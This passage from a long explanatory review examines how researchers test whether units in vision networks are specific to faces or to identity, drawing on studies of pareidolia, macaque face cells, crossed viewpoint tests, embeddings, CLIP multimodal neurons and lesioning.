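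Also, the frozen layers had probably already been trained on pictures with visible human faces. Zhao and colleagues say that the human faces in the original training photographs were blurred, but that version of ImageNet dates from 2021, and the standard weights for older networks such as VGG16 were probably trained on the unblurred pictures. Animal faces are an unlikely cause of the main effects, which persisted in a second experiment when the researchers used another collection and removed the animals.

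### Arrangement matters for letters too

Many psychologists attribute the inversion effect to configural processing, the use of spatial relations between parts rather than the parts themselves. A feature could be configural without being specific to faces. *Configural processing as an optimized strategy for robust object recognition* (Jang, Sinha and Boix, 2024) tested this possibility with patterns made of handwritten letters.

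In the local task, the patterns had different letters in the same layout. In the configural task, they had the same letters in different layouts. The network received one pattern, rotated or shrunk, and had to choose its match from four patterns that were not in the training data.

Networks learned both tasks. With new letters, accuracy fell markedly on the local task but stayed the same on the configural task. Networks trained with both kinds of information later did much better with layout alone than with letters alone. Units in early layers mostly followed letters, and units in later layers increasingly followed layout. The pattern also held for faces and did not require recurrent connections, which feed a layer's output back into the same or an earlier layer.

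In the first version of the local task, a network could also use a letter's position to identify the pattern. Jang and colleagues removed this cue by shuffling the letters' positions during training and testing, and skill at one task then hardly transferred to the other.

These results also complicate the usual interpretation of inversion effects. Layout held up better than local detail under rotation, so a configural feature in a network may still respond to upside-down faces if training rewarded tolerance to rotation. The fixed template fails on upside-down faces even though it doesn't represent relations between parts flexibly. Because whether a feature's response drops under inversion depends heavily on its training, researchers should test arrangement directly.

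### Peppers that look like faces

People often see faces in objects such as peppers and coffee cups, an effect psychologists call face pareidolia. Pictures of these objects are useful because they show something like eyes and a mouth but no skin or hair. Gupta and Dobs (2025), in *Human-like face pareidolia emerges in deep neural networks*, used 32 face-like objects, 32 ordinary objects of the same kinds, and 32 varied human faces. A face-like pepper and an ordinary pepper have similar colours and materials, so comparing them controls for more than comparing faces with chairs does.

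The researchers trained five VGG16 networks on different tasks, then compared each layer's dissimilarity matrix with two ideal matrices. One grouped face-like objects with real faces, and the other grouped them with ordinary objects. Partial correlations separated the contributions of the two.

They also covered small regions of each face-like object and measured how this changed a network's choice between "face" and "object". The last two columns below give the share of pixels in the eye and mouth regions that supported each answer.

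| Training | Peak match, grouped with faces | Peak match, grouped with objects | Eyes, for "face" / "object" | Mouth, for "face" / "object" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People and object categories | 0.25 | 0.36 | 0.72 / much lower | 0.67 / much lower |
| Object categories | 0.31 | 0.43 | 0.42 / 0.56 | 0.64 / 0.37 |
| People | 0.12 | 0.58 | 0.46 / 0.52 | 0.49 / 0.50 |
| People and one "object" class | 0.13 | 0.55 | 0.48 / 0.53 | 0.63 / 0.35 |
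| Object categories and one "face" class | – | 0.32 | 0.52 / 0.50 | 0.65 / 0.30 |

Learning object categories made networks represent face-like objects more similarly to real faces. A network trained only to identify people separated real faces sharply from everything else. This separation isn't clear evidence that its features are specific to faces, because the network had trained only on faces and may have represented all unfamiliar pictures poorly.

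Only the network trained on both people and object categories clearly relied on the eyes, which earlier research suggests matter most to humans. However, the maps partly reflect later training, because the researchers replaced each network's final layer and retrained its fully connected layers on 1,000 faces and 1,000 objects to get a "face" or "object" answer. The score also counts pixels regardless of how much each one mattered.

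Gupta and Dobs did not match their main pictures for brightness or contrast. In a control analysis, they adjusted the luminance histograms and amplitude spectra with a colour version of SHINE, and the similarity between face-like objects and real faces shrank. Either some of the similarity came from simple image statistics, or the adjustment damaged the pictures enough to hide the face. Early layers in all five networks grouped face-like objects with real faces, which fits the first explanation. People probably also frame photographs of face-like objects like portraits, which could add to the similarity.

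Zhao and colleagues' networks classified 13% to 20% of 300 face-like objects as faces, compared with 5% to 7% of ordinary objects. This comparison is weaker because the ordinary objects came from a different collection and were not matched to the face-like ones, so picture quality or framing could account for some of the gap. The networks still classified at least 80% of the face-like objects as objects.

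Researchers disagree about whether a response to a face-like object, such as a pepper that looks like a face, counts against a feature's specificity to faces. On a strict definition it does, because a pepper is not a face. But the response could also be evidence for a face feature, because the pepper's parts are arranged like a face's even though it lacks facial skin, and people respond to it too. To decide between these interpretations, a researcher needs to rearrange the object's parts. If the feature still responds, it was responding to the parts rather than their arrangement.

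Sharma, Vinken and Livingstone (2023), in *When the whole is only the parts*, found that monkey face cells, neurons that respond more to faces than to other objects, also responded selectively to face-like objects. Most of this response came from the objects' parts, not their face-like arrangement. A network unit that responds to both peppers and people may likewise be responding to two dark discs.

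### The dispute over face cells

If monkey face cells only detect general shapes, a network unit that imitates them well is no more specific to faces than they are. Vinken, Prince and colleagues (2023), in *The neural code for “face cells” is not face-specific*, recorded responses to hundreds of objects in and around macaque face areas. The cells' graded responses to non-face objects predicted how face-selective they were. Colour and simple shape properties did not explain this relationship, so a real face cell is more complicated than the button detector. A single set of weights on the features of networks trained on objects did predict face selectivity.

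Harvard describes experiments in which an algorithm called XDream generated pictures that strongly activated face cells. People judged that these pictures did not look much like faces, though they looked slightly more like faces than the pictures generated for other cells. Face cells evidently respond to visual features that people do not recognise as a face.

The networks that Vinken and colleagues used were probably trained on photographs that included faces. Khosla and Wehbe (2026) tried to avoid this in *Higher visual areas act like domain-general filters with strong selectivity*. They trained a randomly initialised network to predict brain scans of people looking at photographs, including activity in the fusiform face area, and then repeated the training without any photographs labelled as containing a person.

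To find out what the model responded to, the researchers marked the part of each new photograph that activated it most and compared that part with labelled regions, such as "head" or "window". The score is the area of overlap divided by the total area the two regions cover. If a 100-pixel marked region and an 80-pixel head share 20 pixels, the score is 20/160, or 0.125, which is close to the median for heads in the fully trained model.

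Without photographs of people in training, the median fell from about 0.13 to 0.08. "Head" was still the best-matching label for 1,935 voxels (small blocks of brain tissue), down from 2,192. Removing photographs of animals as well did not change the conclusion. Khosla and Wehbe argue that the face area acts as a filter for general visual patterns, which faces happen to match especially well. Pictures generated to activate the deprived model's face voxels contained concentric circles.

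The model was trained without images of people, but on brain responses from subjects who had seen people. A face area shaped by years of looking at faces might respond weakly to anything round, and a network could learn the shape preference from those weak responses. The experiment therefore shows that responses to things other than faces contain enough information to predict face selectivity, but not that a brain could develop this selectivity without seeing faces.

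Khosla and Wehbe also argue that if the selectivity came from simpler features such as eyes or skin, their comparison with labels would have revealed it. This argument works only for features that have a label. Concentric circles presumably had none, so a circle detector could have received the label "head" because heads were the roundest things with a label.

### A code that changes after 100 milliseconds

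In *Rapid concerted switching of the neural code in the inferotemporal cortex*, Shi, Bi and colleagues (2026) found evidence for face-specific tuning by tracking how cells' responses change over time. They showed a macaque 1,525 faces and 1,392 objects for 150 milliseconds each, and ran similar experiments on two others. They described each picture by 60 numbers from a late layer of AlexNet. For each cell, they fitted one set of weights, or axis, to its responses to objects and another to its responses to faces.

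Averaged over the whole response, a cell's face axis and object axis were almost uncorrelated, though they should have matched if the cell had one fixed tuning. The object axes mostly pointed towards the part of the space where faces lie, as Vinken and colleagues' account predicts, but the face axes pointed in many directions. Neither axis could predict the cell's responses to the other kind of picture.

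The researchers found the reason by fitting the axes in 20-millisecond windows. From about 50 to 100 milliseconds after the picture appeared, the two axes were positively correlated, so the cells treated faces and objects similarly. The correlation then became negative because the tuning to faces changed while the tuning to objects stayed the same. In the face area ML, 62% of the cells clearly reversed their preference along the two main dimensions. In the earlier example, such a cell would first respond more to Anna's rounder face and then more to Beth's.

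The cells also became sensitive to new details, such as the distance between the eyes. With enough cells, the later responses were better for reconstructing the face the monkey had seen. The early code seems suited to detecting a face and the later one to telling faces apart.

Several controls make a trivial explanation less likely:

- AlexNet units, which have a single axis by construction, produced correlated face and object axes in the same analysis. A failure to generalise from objects to faces therefore cannot explain the difference.
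- The 100 most effective non-face pictures produced responses 1.29 times as strong as the 100 least effective faces, but only the faces triggered the change. Strong activity is not enough.
- Differences in spatial frequency did not explain the change, nor did ordinary adaptation of single cells.
- Some degraded faces triggered it despite weak responses. The degraded set included Mooney, partly covered and noisy faces.

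Human and monkey faces triggered the change reliably, dog faces variably, and face-like objects weakly. One would expect this ordering from a mechanism that depends on a real face and not just on two dark discs.

The faces were all aligned frontal views, much more alike than the objects, so it is unclear whether face cells also change their tuning for other uniform categories. A large set of closely matched clocks could test this. Shi and colleagues found that many neurons outside the face areas changed their tuning for their own preferred pictures, though usually less strongly. The resulting code for faces may be specific to faces even if a general mechanism produces it.

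Much of the conflict with the other two studies comes from comparing different measurements. Vinken and colleagues predicted how strongly cells prefer faces to objects, which matches Shi and colleagues' early code. Shi and colleagues point out that the earlier work did not analyse changes over time. The brain scans behind Khosla and Wehbe's model are even less able to detect a switch, because they measure blood flow, which changes over seconds. It is still disputed whether "face-specific" should describe a cell's preference for faces or its later tuning to differences among faces.

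### What this means for feedforward models

A feedforward network passes information from input to output once, so each unit gives one response to each picture. Vinken and colleagues argue that a single pass is enough to explain why face cells prefer faces. Khosla and Wehbe's model, which is also feedforward, predicts much of the face area's activity. On both accounts, a face-selective unit in a vision model may be a general shape detector and still be a good model of what the brain does.

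Shi and colleagues' results suggest that such a unit can reproduce only part of a face cell's behavior. The Transmitter's *Switching neural code may solve ongoing face-recognition debate* (2026) similarly concludes that artificial networks with stable tuning may not fully model primate vision. Shi and colleagues propose that local recurrent connections cause the change. They also trained a small recurrent network to reverse its responses, which it did through inhibition between units. Because the network was trained to make that reversal, the result shows that the mechanism could work but not that the brain uses it.

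Their findings do not prevent a feedforward network from having face-specific features. The AlexNet units had a single axis because the researchers built the feature space from the same layer. A later layer can treat faces and objects differently. Suppose *R* is roundness, from 0 to 5, and *F* is the output of a face detector, 10 for a face and 0 for anything else. A second layer can compute

*r* = *R* + *F* − 2 × max(0, *R* + *F* − 10)

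For an object, the last term is zero and the response is *R*, so rounder objects produce stronger responses. For a face, the response is 10 − *R*, so rounder faces produce weaker ones. The network reverses its tuning without recurrence, but it uses separate layers to do so rather than changing the response of one unit over time.

This scheme needs a face detector first, and that detector could itself be a button detector. Researchers studying a vision model should therefore run the prediction test on both stages. They can use an earlier layer to fit weights on non-face pictures, then check whether those weights predict the average response to faces and whether they predict which faces produce the strongest responses. The second check matters because a network can prefer faces before it has learned anything about how they differ, as Baek and colleagues' untrained units show.

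## What makes a feature specific to identity

A feature that responds only to faces may respond equally to everyone's face. It may also separate the people in a test by something temporary, such as the angle of the head. An identity-specific feature has to meet two demands:

- Pictures of one person under different conditions produce similar responses.
- Pictures of different people under the same conditions produce different responses.

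A feature can easily meet one demand without meeting the other. A feature that responded with 5 to every picture would meet the first perfectly. A comparison of raw pixels meets the second, because pictures of two people differ in many pixels even when the pose and light are the same.

### The crossed test

Suppose Anna's photographs come from a passport office and Beth's from a collection of profile portraits. A researcher who compares them is comparing views as well as people. This test includes only Anna from the front and Beth in profile, and leaves out the other two combinations. The responses are invented:

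| Feature | Anna, front | Beth, profile | Anna, profile | Beth, front |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Viewpoint | 8 | 2 | 2 | 8 |
| Anna's front view only | 8 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Person and view mixed | 9 | 2 | 6 | 5 |
| Person | 8 | 1 | 7 | 2 |

On the first two pictures, every feature separates Anna from Beth by 6 or 7. More passport photographs and more profiles would only repeat the mistake. A crossed test shows each person under each condition. Let *D*ₚ be the average difference between different people in the same view, and *D*ᵥ the average difference between two views of the same person. The margin is

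*M* = *D*ₚ − *D*ᵥ

For the viewpoint feature, *M* is 0 − 6 = −6. The feature for Anna's front view gets 3 − 3 = 0, the mixed feature 4 − 3 = 1, and the person feature 6 − 1 = 5.

The mixed feature has a positive margin, but its response to Anna's profile (6) is closer to its response to Beth's front view (5) than to its response to Anna's (9). Researchers should therefore report the worst cases as well as the average. For embeddings, the same calculation works with one minus the cosine similarity in place of the difference.

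Even when a test shows every person in the same set of views, a feature can pass by responding to a lasting trait that many people share. If Anna has dark hair and Beth is blonde, a feature for dark hair passes a test with only these two. The test needs many people, including some of the same sex and age with similar hair and colouring.

### Why turning the head is a harder test than moving it

Pooled texture can tolerate moving or enlarging a face, because both keep the face's proportions, but turning the head changes those proportions. For example, if a patch of skin on the side of the face is at 45 degrees to a patch of equal area on the front, the side patch looks cos 45° = 0.71 times as wide as the front patch when seen from the front. After the head turns by 45 degrees, the side patch faces the camera and the front patch looks narrower, so the ratio of side skin to front skin doubles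 from 0.71 to 1.41.

The turn also narrows the pattern on the front patch, which raises its horizontal frequency by half an octave but doesn't change its vertical frequency. One ear disappears and the outline of the nose appears. Averaging over positions cannot reverse these changes.

Moving the lamp has a similar effect, because the brightness of matt skin depends on its angle to the light. If the lamp is 30 degrees to the left, a patch of cheek facing 30 degrees left has a relative brightness of cos 0° = 1, and one facing 30 degrees right has cos 60° = 0.5. If the lamp moves to 60 degrees left, the values fall to 0.87 and 0.

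The test is weak when its two conditions mirror each other. Moving the lamp from 30 degrees left to 30 degrees right only swaps the brightness of the two sides of the face, so the histogram of a symmetrical face hardly changes. A head turned 30 degrees left is also close to a mirror image of the same head turned 30 degrees right, so many pooled statistics are nearly the same for both views.

| Change | What it alters | Cues that may survive |
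|---|---|---|
| Viewpoint | visible parts, proportions, outline | hair colour, skin tone, shared lighting |
| Lighting | shading, shadows, contrast | outline, hairstyle, background |
| Expression | shape of the mouth and eyes, creases | everything from the same photo session |
| Age | skin, hair, usually the camera and setting | eye colour, sex, ancestry |

Rosemblaum, Guy and colleagues (2025), in *Concurrent emergence of view invariance, sensitivity to critical features*, tested how viewpoint affects comparisons between photographs of 11 men. In raw pixels, a frontal picture and a turned picture of the same man were further apart than frontal pictures of two different men. In the last hidden layer of a network trained on more than 8,000 people, the two pictures of the same man were closer together than the frontal pictures of different men.

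### Embeddings that keep the view and the lighting

An embedding can pass the crossed test and still contain much information about how the picture was taken. In *Deep Convolutional Neural Networks in the Face of Caricature*, Hill, Parde and colleagues (2018) rendered laser scans of 70 men and 70 women from five angles, ranging from frontal to 60 degrees to the side, under either ambient light or a spotlight, which gave 1,400 images. The main network had 101 layers and was trained on about 5.7 million ordinary photographs of 58,020 people.

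The model's 512-number embeddings separated the 140 people almost perfectly. The area under the curve, which is the probability that a random same-person pair is more similar than a random different-person pair, was close to 1, where 0.5 would be chance.

Simple linear models could also use the embeddings to estimate the angle of the head, with an average error of 6.34 degrees. They correctly identified the lighting in 95.21% of the images and the person's sex in 98.21%. On a two-dimensional map of the embeddings, the images formed two large groups by sex, with a cluster for each person inside them. Within each cluster, the images split by lighting and lined up by viewpoint.

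These findings are compatible because changing the person changes the embedding more than changing the conditions does. For example, an embedding of two numbers might place Anna's front view and profile at (10, 0) and (10, 1), and Beth's at (0, 0) and (0, 1). The two people are 10 apart in either view, and the two views of each person are 1 apart. The embedding therefore passes the crossed test with a margin of 9, even though its second number encodes only viewpoint. Because a whole embedding can pass when one of its directions would fail, a researcher who studies single directions has to run the test on each of them.

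Hill and colleagues also varied how distinctive the faces were, by moving each one towards or away from the average face. Faces with 50% or less of their distinctiveness tended to group by viewpoint and lighting instead of by person. Exaggerating distinctiveness to 125% improved recognition, mainly because different people became less similar. Viewpoint and lighting may therefore matter more when the people in a test look alike, which is another reason to include similar faces.

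All ten pictures of each person in the experiment came from a single scan, so freckles, hidden flaws in the scan and the condition of the skin were the same in every picture. The result shows that the embeddings are robust to changes in view and lighting, but not that they would be robust to make-up or twenty years of ageing.

Networks that identify people by their bodies show the same mixture. *Dissecting Human Body Representations in Deep Networks Trained for Person Identification* (2025) reports that linear models can predict gender, viewpoint and even the source dataset from the embeddings. The stronger networks seemed to retain more of this information than the weaker ones. The dataset information is worrying because, if each person appears in only one dataset, an embedding direction that distinguishes the datasets will also separate many of the people.

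### Facial features that change who someone is

Some parts of a face matter much more than others to human judgments of identity. Rosemblaum and colleagues summarise earlier experiments in which Naphtali Abudarham and Galit Yovel identified "critical" facial features, such as the thickness of the lips and eyebrows. Replacing these features makes people see a different person, while replacing the others does not. People are also just as sensitive to the critical features when the head turns, so these features could help in recognising someone from a new angle.

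Rosemblaum and colleagues tested whether a network shares this sensitivity. For each of 25 people, they compared a reference photograph with four others:

- another photograph of the same person
- that photograph with non-critical features replaced
- that photograph with critical features replaced
- a photograph of someone else

Replacing critical features and replacing non-critical ones changed the raw pixels equally on average, so critical features are not simply the ones that change the picture more. In the fully trained network, replacing critical features moved the face much further from the reference than replacing non-critical ones did. The altered face was about as far from the reference as a different person's face. According to earlier work cited in the paper, networks trained on objects do not show this sensitivity, and networks trained on faces show it only in their later layers.

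This control is useful because it matches the amount of pixel change. However, human judgment determines which features count as critical. A network that matches people here is sensitive to the differences they consider important, but it could still misidentify real people, for example after they pluck their eyebrows.

### How much training it takes

To find out what produces these properties, Rosemblaum and colleagues trained VGG-16 on 64 collections of faces, with 2 to 1,000 people and 1 to 300 photographs of each person. For collections of up to 100 people, they averaged the results of 30 networks trained on different samples.

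Accuracy on LFW never exceeded 75% when the network was trained on fewer than 10 people, however many photographs there were of each, or on fewer than 5 photographs per person, even with 1,000 people. Both numbers matter because the network needs several photographs of each person to learn which differences to ignore, and many people to learn which differences distinguish one person from another. With 500 or 1,000 people, 10 photographs of each were enough for the network to group faces by person across views.

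Across the 64 networks, sensitivity to critical features accounted for 89% of the variation in LFW accuracy and 86% of the variation in the margin between people and views, compared with 30% and 21% for sensitivity to non-critical features. Rosemblaum and colleagues infer that recognition, tolerance of viewpoint and sensitivity to critical features depend on similar information. That is plausible, but all three improve with more training, so they could rise together without depending on similar information. A stronger test would be to make one network insensitive to critical features and measure whether its tolerance of viewpoint falls.

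Training on faces also matters more than training on a similar number of other pictures. Blauch, Behrmann and Plaut (2020), in *Computational insights into human perceptual expertise for familiar and unfamiliar face recognition*, compared three copies of VGG-16: one trained on faces, one on a similar number of object photographs, and one with random weights. They tested each on LFW photographs of people who were not in its training set. They measured *d*′, which is roughly the distance, in standard deviations, between the scores for same-person and different-person pairs, where 0 is chance.

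The network trained on faces exceeded 3 in its last hidden layer, while the other two stayed below 0.7 in every layer. Zhao and colleagues found that networks trained on objects can separate faces from objects very well, so good face detection evidently does not guarantee good identity features. The object network also serves as a baseline for shortcuts, because it received the same photographs, with the same hairstyles and backgrounds, and these cues helped it little in telling identities apart.

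Increasing the share of available people used to train the face network from 1% to 10%, and then to 100%, improved its performance on people it hadn't been trained on by roughly the same amount each time. Much of what it learned from the people in its training set therefore applied to new ones.

Blauch and colleagues then trained the networks further on other photographs of the people in the test. In one experiment with 100 new people, the face network reached a *d*′ of about 6 after 10 photographs of each, with only its last layer learning. The object network reached only about 5 after 400 photographs of each, even though all its layers could change. The face network's existing features already worked for new people, so the last layer only had to learn which name to link them to.

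They also compared the face network with 23 students on 400 difficult pairs of photographs of Australian celebrities. The students did slightly better in the first session, but the difference was not statistically significant. They did clearly better when they repeated the same pairs. The comparison may favour people, because a similar network was used to select the difficult pairs and some students may have known some of the celebrities.

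A network can contain information about identity and still score low on a similarity test. Cosine similarity uses every number in a layer, so a few directions that vary with the person can get lost among many that vary with other things. *Position* (2026), a paper on whether models that estimate age also process identity, uses two tests for this reason. One compares a layer's averaged responses directly, on LFW, on pairs taken 30 years apart and on pairs of frontal and profile pictures. The other freezes the model and trains a new layer on top of it to recognise people. As the paper points out, the second test creates a new face recognition system. Success would therefore show that the age model's responses contain usable information about identity, but not that the model had already organised faces by person.

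### Changing the picture and keeping the person

A feature can pass every control for simple image statistics and still fail to track a person's identity. Grossman, Gaziv and colleagues (2019) give an example in *Convergent evolution of face spaces across human face-selective neuronal groups*, which compares a network with the human brain. They used recordings from electrodes that doctors had placed in the brains of epilepsy patients. In 33 patients, 96 recording sites responded more to faces than to places and patterns.

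Researchers showed three sets of ten faces and measured how differently sites in the brain responded to each pair within a set. They compared these differences with those in the face recognition network VGG-Face. The middle layers matched the brain, while the early layers and the layers that best identify people did not. A network with random weights did not match, but one trained on objects matched about as well as VGG-Face, so the match does not require training on identity.

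Next, they altered the pictures that they gave to the network and compared its new responses with the original brain recordings. They could make all six changes only for a set of ten famous people:

| Change to the network's pictures | Match to the brain |
|---|---|
| equal brightness | no significant change |
| black background | no significant change |
| greyscale | no significant change |
| same person, new expression or haircut | significantly lower |
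| same person, about 45° turn | significantly lower |
| same person, about 90° turn | gone |

The network's own responses followed the same pattern. In the layers that matched the brain, the distances between faces before and after a change correlated at 0.93 to 0.97 for the first three changes, but only 0.37 to 0.59 for the last three. VGG-Face's top layer was more robust to these changes. A classifier could identify the people from that layer with 92% accuracy, compared with 63% and 66% from the two layers that matched the brain best.

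So those middle layers do more than measure brightness or background, and contain some information about the person, but they mostly represent how a particular picture of a face looks. A researcher who tested them only with greyscale images and plain backgrounds might have thought they were specific to identity.

The evidence about the brain is less direct. The patients never saw the altered pictures, so their face areas might have been less affected by the changes than the network's middle layers were. They were also watching for repeated pictures rather than naming people, and a task that required recognition might have produced a different match. Ten faces give only 45 pairs, so the experiment could have missed a small effect of colour or background.

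### Pairs that make models disagree

Comparing networks with human judgments has a related problem. People's judgments of random frontal faces could not separate the six networks that Guo and colleagues tested, just as GIST had kept up with face networks in Jozwik and colleagues' experiment. In random pairs, the simple and the complex differences tend to grow together. Two faces that differ in bone structure, sex and ancestry usually differ in colour and skin pattern too. Invented distances for a pixel model and a person model show the effect:

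| Pair | Pixel model | Person model |
|---|---|---|
| Random 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Random 2 | 5 | 4 |
| Random 3 | 9 | 8 |
| Chosen 1 | 9 | 2 |
| Chosen 2 | 2 | 8 |

Both models rank the random pairs in the same order, so human rankings of these pairs cannot favour either model. They rank the chosen pairs in opposite orders, so a single human ranking of those pairs would distinguish the models. Guo and colleagues suggest that random pairs also fail to distinguish models because deep networks are so flexible that, even with different training, they may come to agree on typical faces.

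The six networks, all versions of VGG-16, had learned different tasks:

- naming people in photographs
- naming synthetic people
- rebuilding photographs of faces from an embedding
- rebuilding synthetic faces from an embedding
- inverse rendering, which means recovering the shape, surface, expression, pose and lighting that produced a synthetic face
- naming objects in photographs

To find informative pairs, the researchers treated each network in turn as if it were the human observer. They trained a twin of it from a different random start and measured how well the twin predicted its judgments (*r*₁) and how well the best rival did (*r*₂). The value of a set of faces is the average, over all the networks and their layers, of

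*u* = −exp[−10(*r*₁ − *r*₂)]

If the twin scores 0.9, *u* is about −0.37 when the best rival scores 0.8 and about −0.002 when it scores 0.3. If the best rival beats the twin by 0.1, *u* falls to about −2.7. The formula therefore gives the lowest values to sets in which a researcher would pick the wrong network. A program adjusted the settings of a face generator step by step to increase the average, within limits that kept the faces looking natural.

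The experiment used three kinds of faces: frontal synthetic faces, synthetic faces paired with heads turned 45 degrees apart, and photorealistic faces from an image generator. For each kind, the researchers made 12 random sets and 12 chosen sets, and 12 of the 864 participants judged each set. On each screen, a participant placed six pairs on a vertical scale from "same person" to the most different pair. The researchers then correlated this order with the order each network predicted.

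| Faces | Best networks, random pairs | Best networks, chosen pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic, frontal | no significant differences | all except the synthetic naming and rebuilding networks |
| Synthetic, turned | inverse rendering, synthetic naming, photo rebuilding | inverse rendering, photo rebuilding |
| Photorealistic | photo naming | photo naming, objects |

Across all conditions combined, the networks trained on inverse rendering, naming people in photographs, and naming objects performed best, with no significant difference between the three. Guo and colleagues argue that all three tasks favour information that stays the same when the view or lighting changes. The networks trained to rebuild images have to keep pixel details, which may explain why they did worse overall.

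No network predicted a person's choices as well as other participants' rankings did. For frontal faces, this gap was larger with the chosen pairs, so a network that seems almost as good as possible on random faces may look much worse on a more demanding set. The middle layers best predicted the judgments for frontal synthetic faces, and the late layers did so for photorealistic ones, so no single layer corresponds to human judgments of similarity.

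The network trained to name people in photographs identified the right person in 95.7% of its validation images but, surprisingly, was among the worst at predicting human judgments of turned synthetic faces. Guo and colleagues suggest that such networks depend on cues tied to a particular view. The network may also have done worse because synthetic faces look different from the photographs it trained on, though the network that rebuilt photographs had not trained on synthetic faces either and did well.

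The experiment controlled for viewpoint by giving all six pairs on a screen the same two head angles, so a feature that depended only on angle would have scored every pair the same. Some of the angles, such as 24 degrees one way and 21 degrees the other, were close to mirror images, which probably made the test easier. More importantly, the researchers paired different faces at random, so the experiment mostly tests comparisons between different people and does not directly test whether a network represents two views of the same person similarly. The inverse rendering network may also have benefited from training with the generator that produced two of the three kinds of test faces. The experiment included only one version of each kind of training, all in one architecture, so the ranking may not hold for other designs.

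### Photographs, drawings and written names

Models such as CLIP allow a stronger test because they learn from pictures and captions together. *What do we learn from inverting CLIP models?* (2024) cites a 2021 finding by Goh and colleagues that some of CLIP's units respond to the same concept in photographs, drawings and images of its written name. *Color in Visual-Language Models* (2025) calls these units multimodal neurons.

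Similar cells exist in the human medial temporal lobe, a region that includes the hippocampus and is important for memory. *Multimodal neural networks better explain multivoxel patterns in the hippocampus* (2022) describes a cell that responded to different pictures of an actress, including photographs of her disguised as Catwoman, one of her film roles. Other cells of this kind also respond to the person's spoken name. The paper reports that models trained on more than one kind of input consistently explained activity in the hippocampus better than models trained on a single kind.

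If a feature responds to both a person's face and their written name, that rules out more alternative explanations than a response to the face across any change of viewpoint. The letters of a name share no skin, shading or facial shape with a portrait, so neither a texture detector nor a face template could explain both responses. The feature must combine at least two kinds of evidence about the person.

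It does not follow that the feature recognises the person's face. Suppose that a unit for the actress adds 6 points for her written name, 4 for the Catwoman costume and 1 for her face:

| Picture | Response |
|---|---|
| Her written name | 6 |
| Photograph of her in costume | 5 |
| Drawing of her in costume | 5 |
| Another woman in the costume | 4 |
| Photograph of her in ordinary clothes | 1 |

In the first three pictures, the unit seems to respond to the actress across three very different formats. The last two pictures show that it mostly responds to the costume. The cell in the human brain also responded to other pictures of the actress, so the costume probably doesn't explain all of its activity. However, it may have responded to the Catwoman photographs because the costume was associated with her, rather than because of her face.

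Written text is an even easier shortcut in CLIP. *Reading Isn't Believing* (2021) discusses typographic attacks, in which a word placed in a picture causes a classifier to misidentify the object shown. Written names could similarly affect how a model identifies people, since press photographs often contain name badges, captions and shirts with names on the back. A unit that detects the written name would then respond to many photographs of the right person and appear to recognise the face.

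As with freckles, whether this counts as a shortcut depends on the claim. A unit that represents the actress as a concept should respond to her name, but if the claim is that it identifies her by her face, her name and costume are rival explanations for its response. Such units also require a person's name to appear often enough in captions, so they cannot replace the general features that let a face recognition model compare two photographs of a stranger.

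Another crossed test can separate the cues. *Color in Visual-Language Models* gave CLIP a version of the Stroop test, which sets the meaning of a colour word against the colour of its letters. An equivalent test for people would use photographs of Anna labelled with Beth's name and photographs of Beth labelled with Anna's. A unit for Anna's face should respond to photographs of Anna whatever the label, while a unit for her written name should respond to the photographs of Beth that carry it. Swapping their clothes would similarly test whether a unit responds to clothing, and turning their heads would test whether the remaining response depends on one view of the face.

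## Whether the model uses what the feature encodes

A unit could respond to Anna's face under any label, in any clothes and from any angle, and still make no difference to the model's answers, because the layers after it might give its response no weight. Three claims are easy to confuse here:

- The feature carries information about faces or people, so its response differs between them.
- A decoder, usually a simple classifier trained on the responses, can read that information out.
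- The model's own decision depends on the feature.

The first claim, that a layer contains information about identity, is weak because the pixels already contain all the visual information that any later layer has. The second, that a linear decoder can read that information, is stronger. Suppose a unit responds with 1 or 9 to photographs of Anna and with 5 to photographs of Beth. Its responses distinguish the two people perfectly, but a linear decoder would fail because no single threshold separates them. To test the third claim, that the model uses the information, researchers have to change something inside the model.

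An invented network shows how far encoding and use can diverge. Units A and B both follow skin texture, unit C follows the width of the jaw, and the score for "Anna" is

score = 0 × A + 100 × B + 2 × C

| Face | A | B | C | Score | Score without A | Score without B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smooth skin | 2 | 0.02 | 3 | 8 | 8 | 6 |
| Freckled skin | 8 | 0.08 | 3 | 14 | 14 | 6 |

A decoder could read skin texture from either unit. Unit A changes much more with texture, but the output doesn't depend on it. Unit B accounts for the whole effect of texture on the score, though it changes so little that a researcher looking for large changes would probably overlook it.

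### How to silence a unit

Suppression tests remove information from the picture. Silencing, also called lesioning, leaves the picture alone and removes a unit's response from the network:

1. Choose the units with one set of images, for example by their selectivity index.
2. Set their responses to zero whenever the network processes a picture.
3. Measure accuracy on faces and on objects with a different set of images, so that accidents of the first set do not affect the result.
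4. Repeat with randomly chosen units from the same layers that are equally active on the test images.

The fourth step matters because silencing a unit with an average response of 8 usually disturbs the next layer more than silencing one with an average of 0.5. These numbers are invented:

| Units silenced | Face accuracy | Object accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 80% |
| Random, equally active | 84% | 75% |
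| Face-selective | 55% | 76% |

Removing the face-selective units lowered performance on faces by 35 points. Removing any equally active units would lower it by 6 points, so the other 29 are specific to the face-selective units. Removing them hurt performance on objects no more than removing random units did.

A small loss is harder to interpret than a large one. If two units carry the same information and the next layer takes the larger response, silencing either one alone may change nothing. If a unit is normally always active, setting it to zero may also make the network fail because its responses have become abnormal. Replacing the unit's response with its average over many images reduces that problem.

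### Face units that help to name dogs

In *Brain-like functional specialization emerges spontaneously in deep neural networks*, Dobs, Martinez and colleagues (2022) trained networks to recognise both faces and objects. The networks developed largely separate systems for the two tasks, although nothing in their design required it. Silencing the units that mattered most for faces impaired face recognition much more than object recognition, and silencing the units that mattered most for objects did the reverse.

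Prince, Alvarez and Konkle (2024), in *Contrastive learning explains the emergence and function of visual category-selective regions*, found a similar separation without training on categories. They trained an AlexNet on ImageNet with a self-supervised method, then identified units selective for faces, bodies, scenes and written words. These units kept their preferences on a second set of images, which was in colour and had more varied objects. As in Janini and Cichy's experiment, units from an untrained network did not keep their preferences.

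To measure how much the network uses its face-selective units, the researchers trained a linear classifier on its second-to-last layer to sort images into the 1,000 ImageNet categories. The classifier's top five choices included the right category 61.5% of the time. The researchers then silenced all the face-selective units. They used one group of images to find the ten categories that lost the most accuracy and another to measure the loss, which averaged 53.2 points. Silencing the scene-selective units instead raised accuracy in the same categories by 2.4 points.

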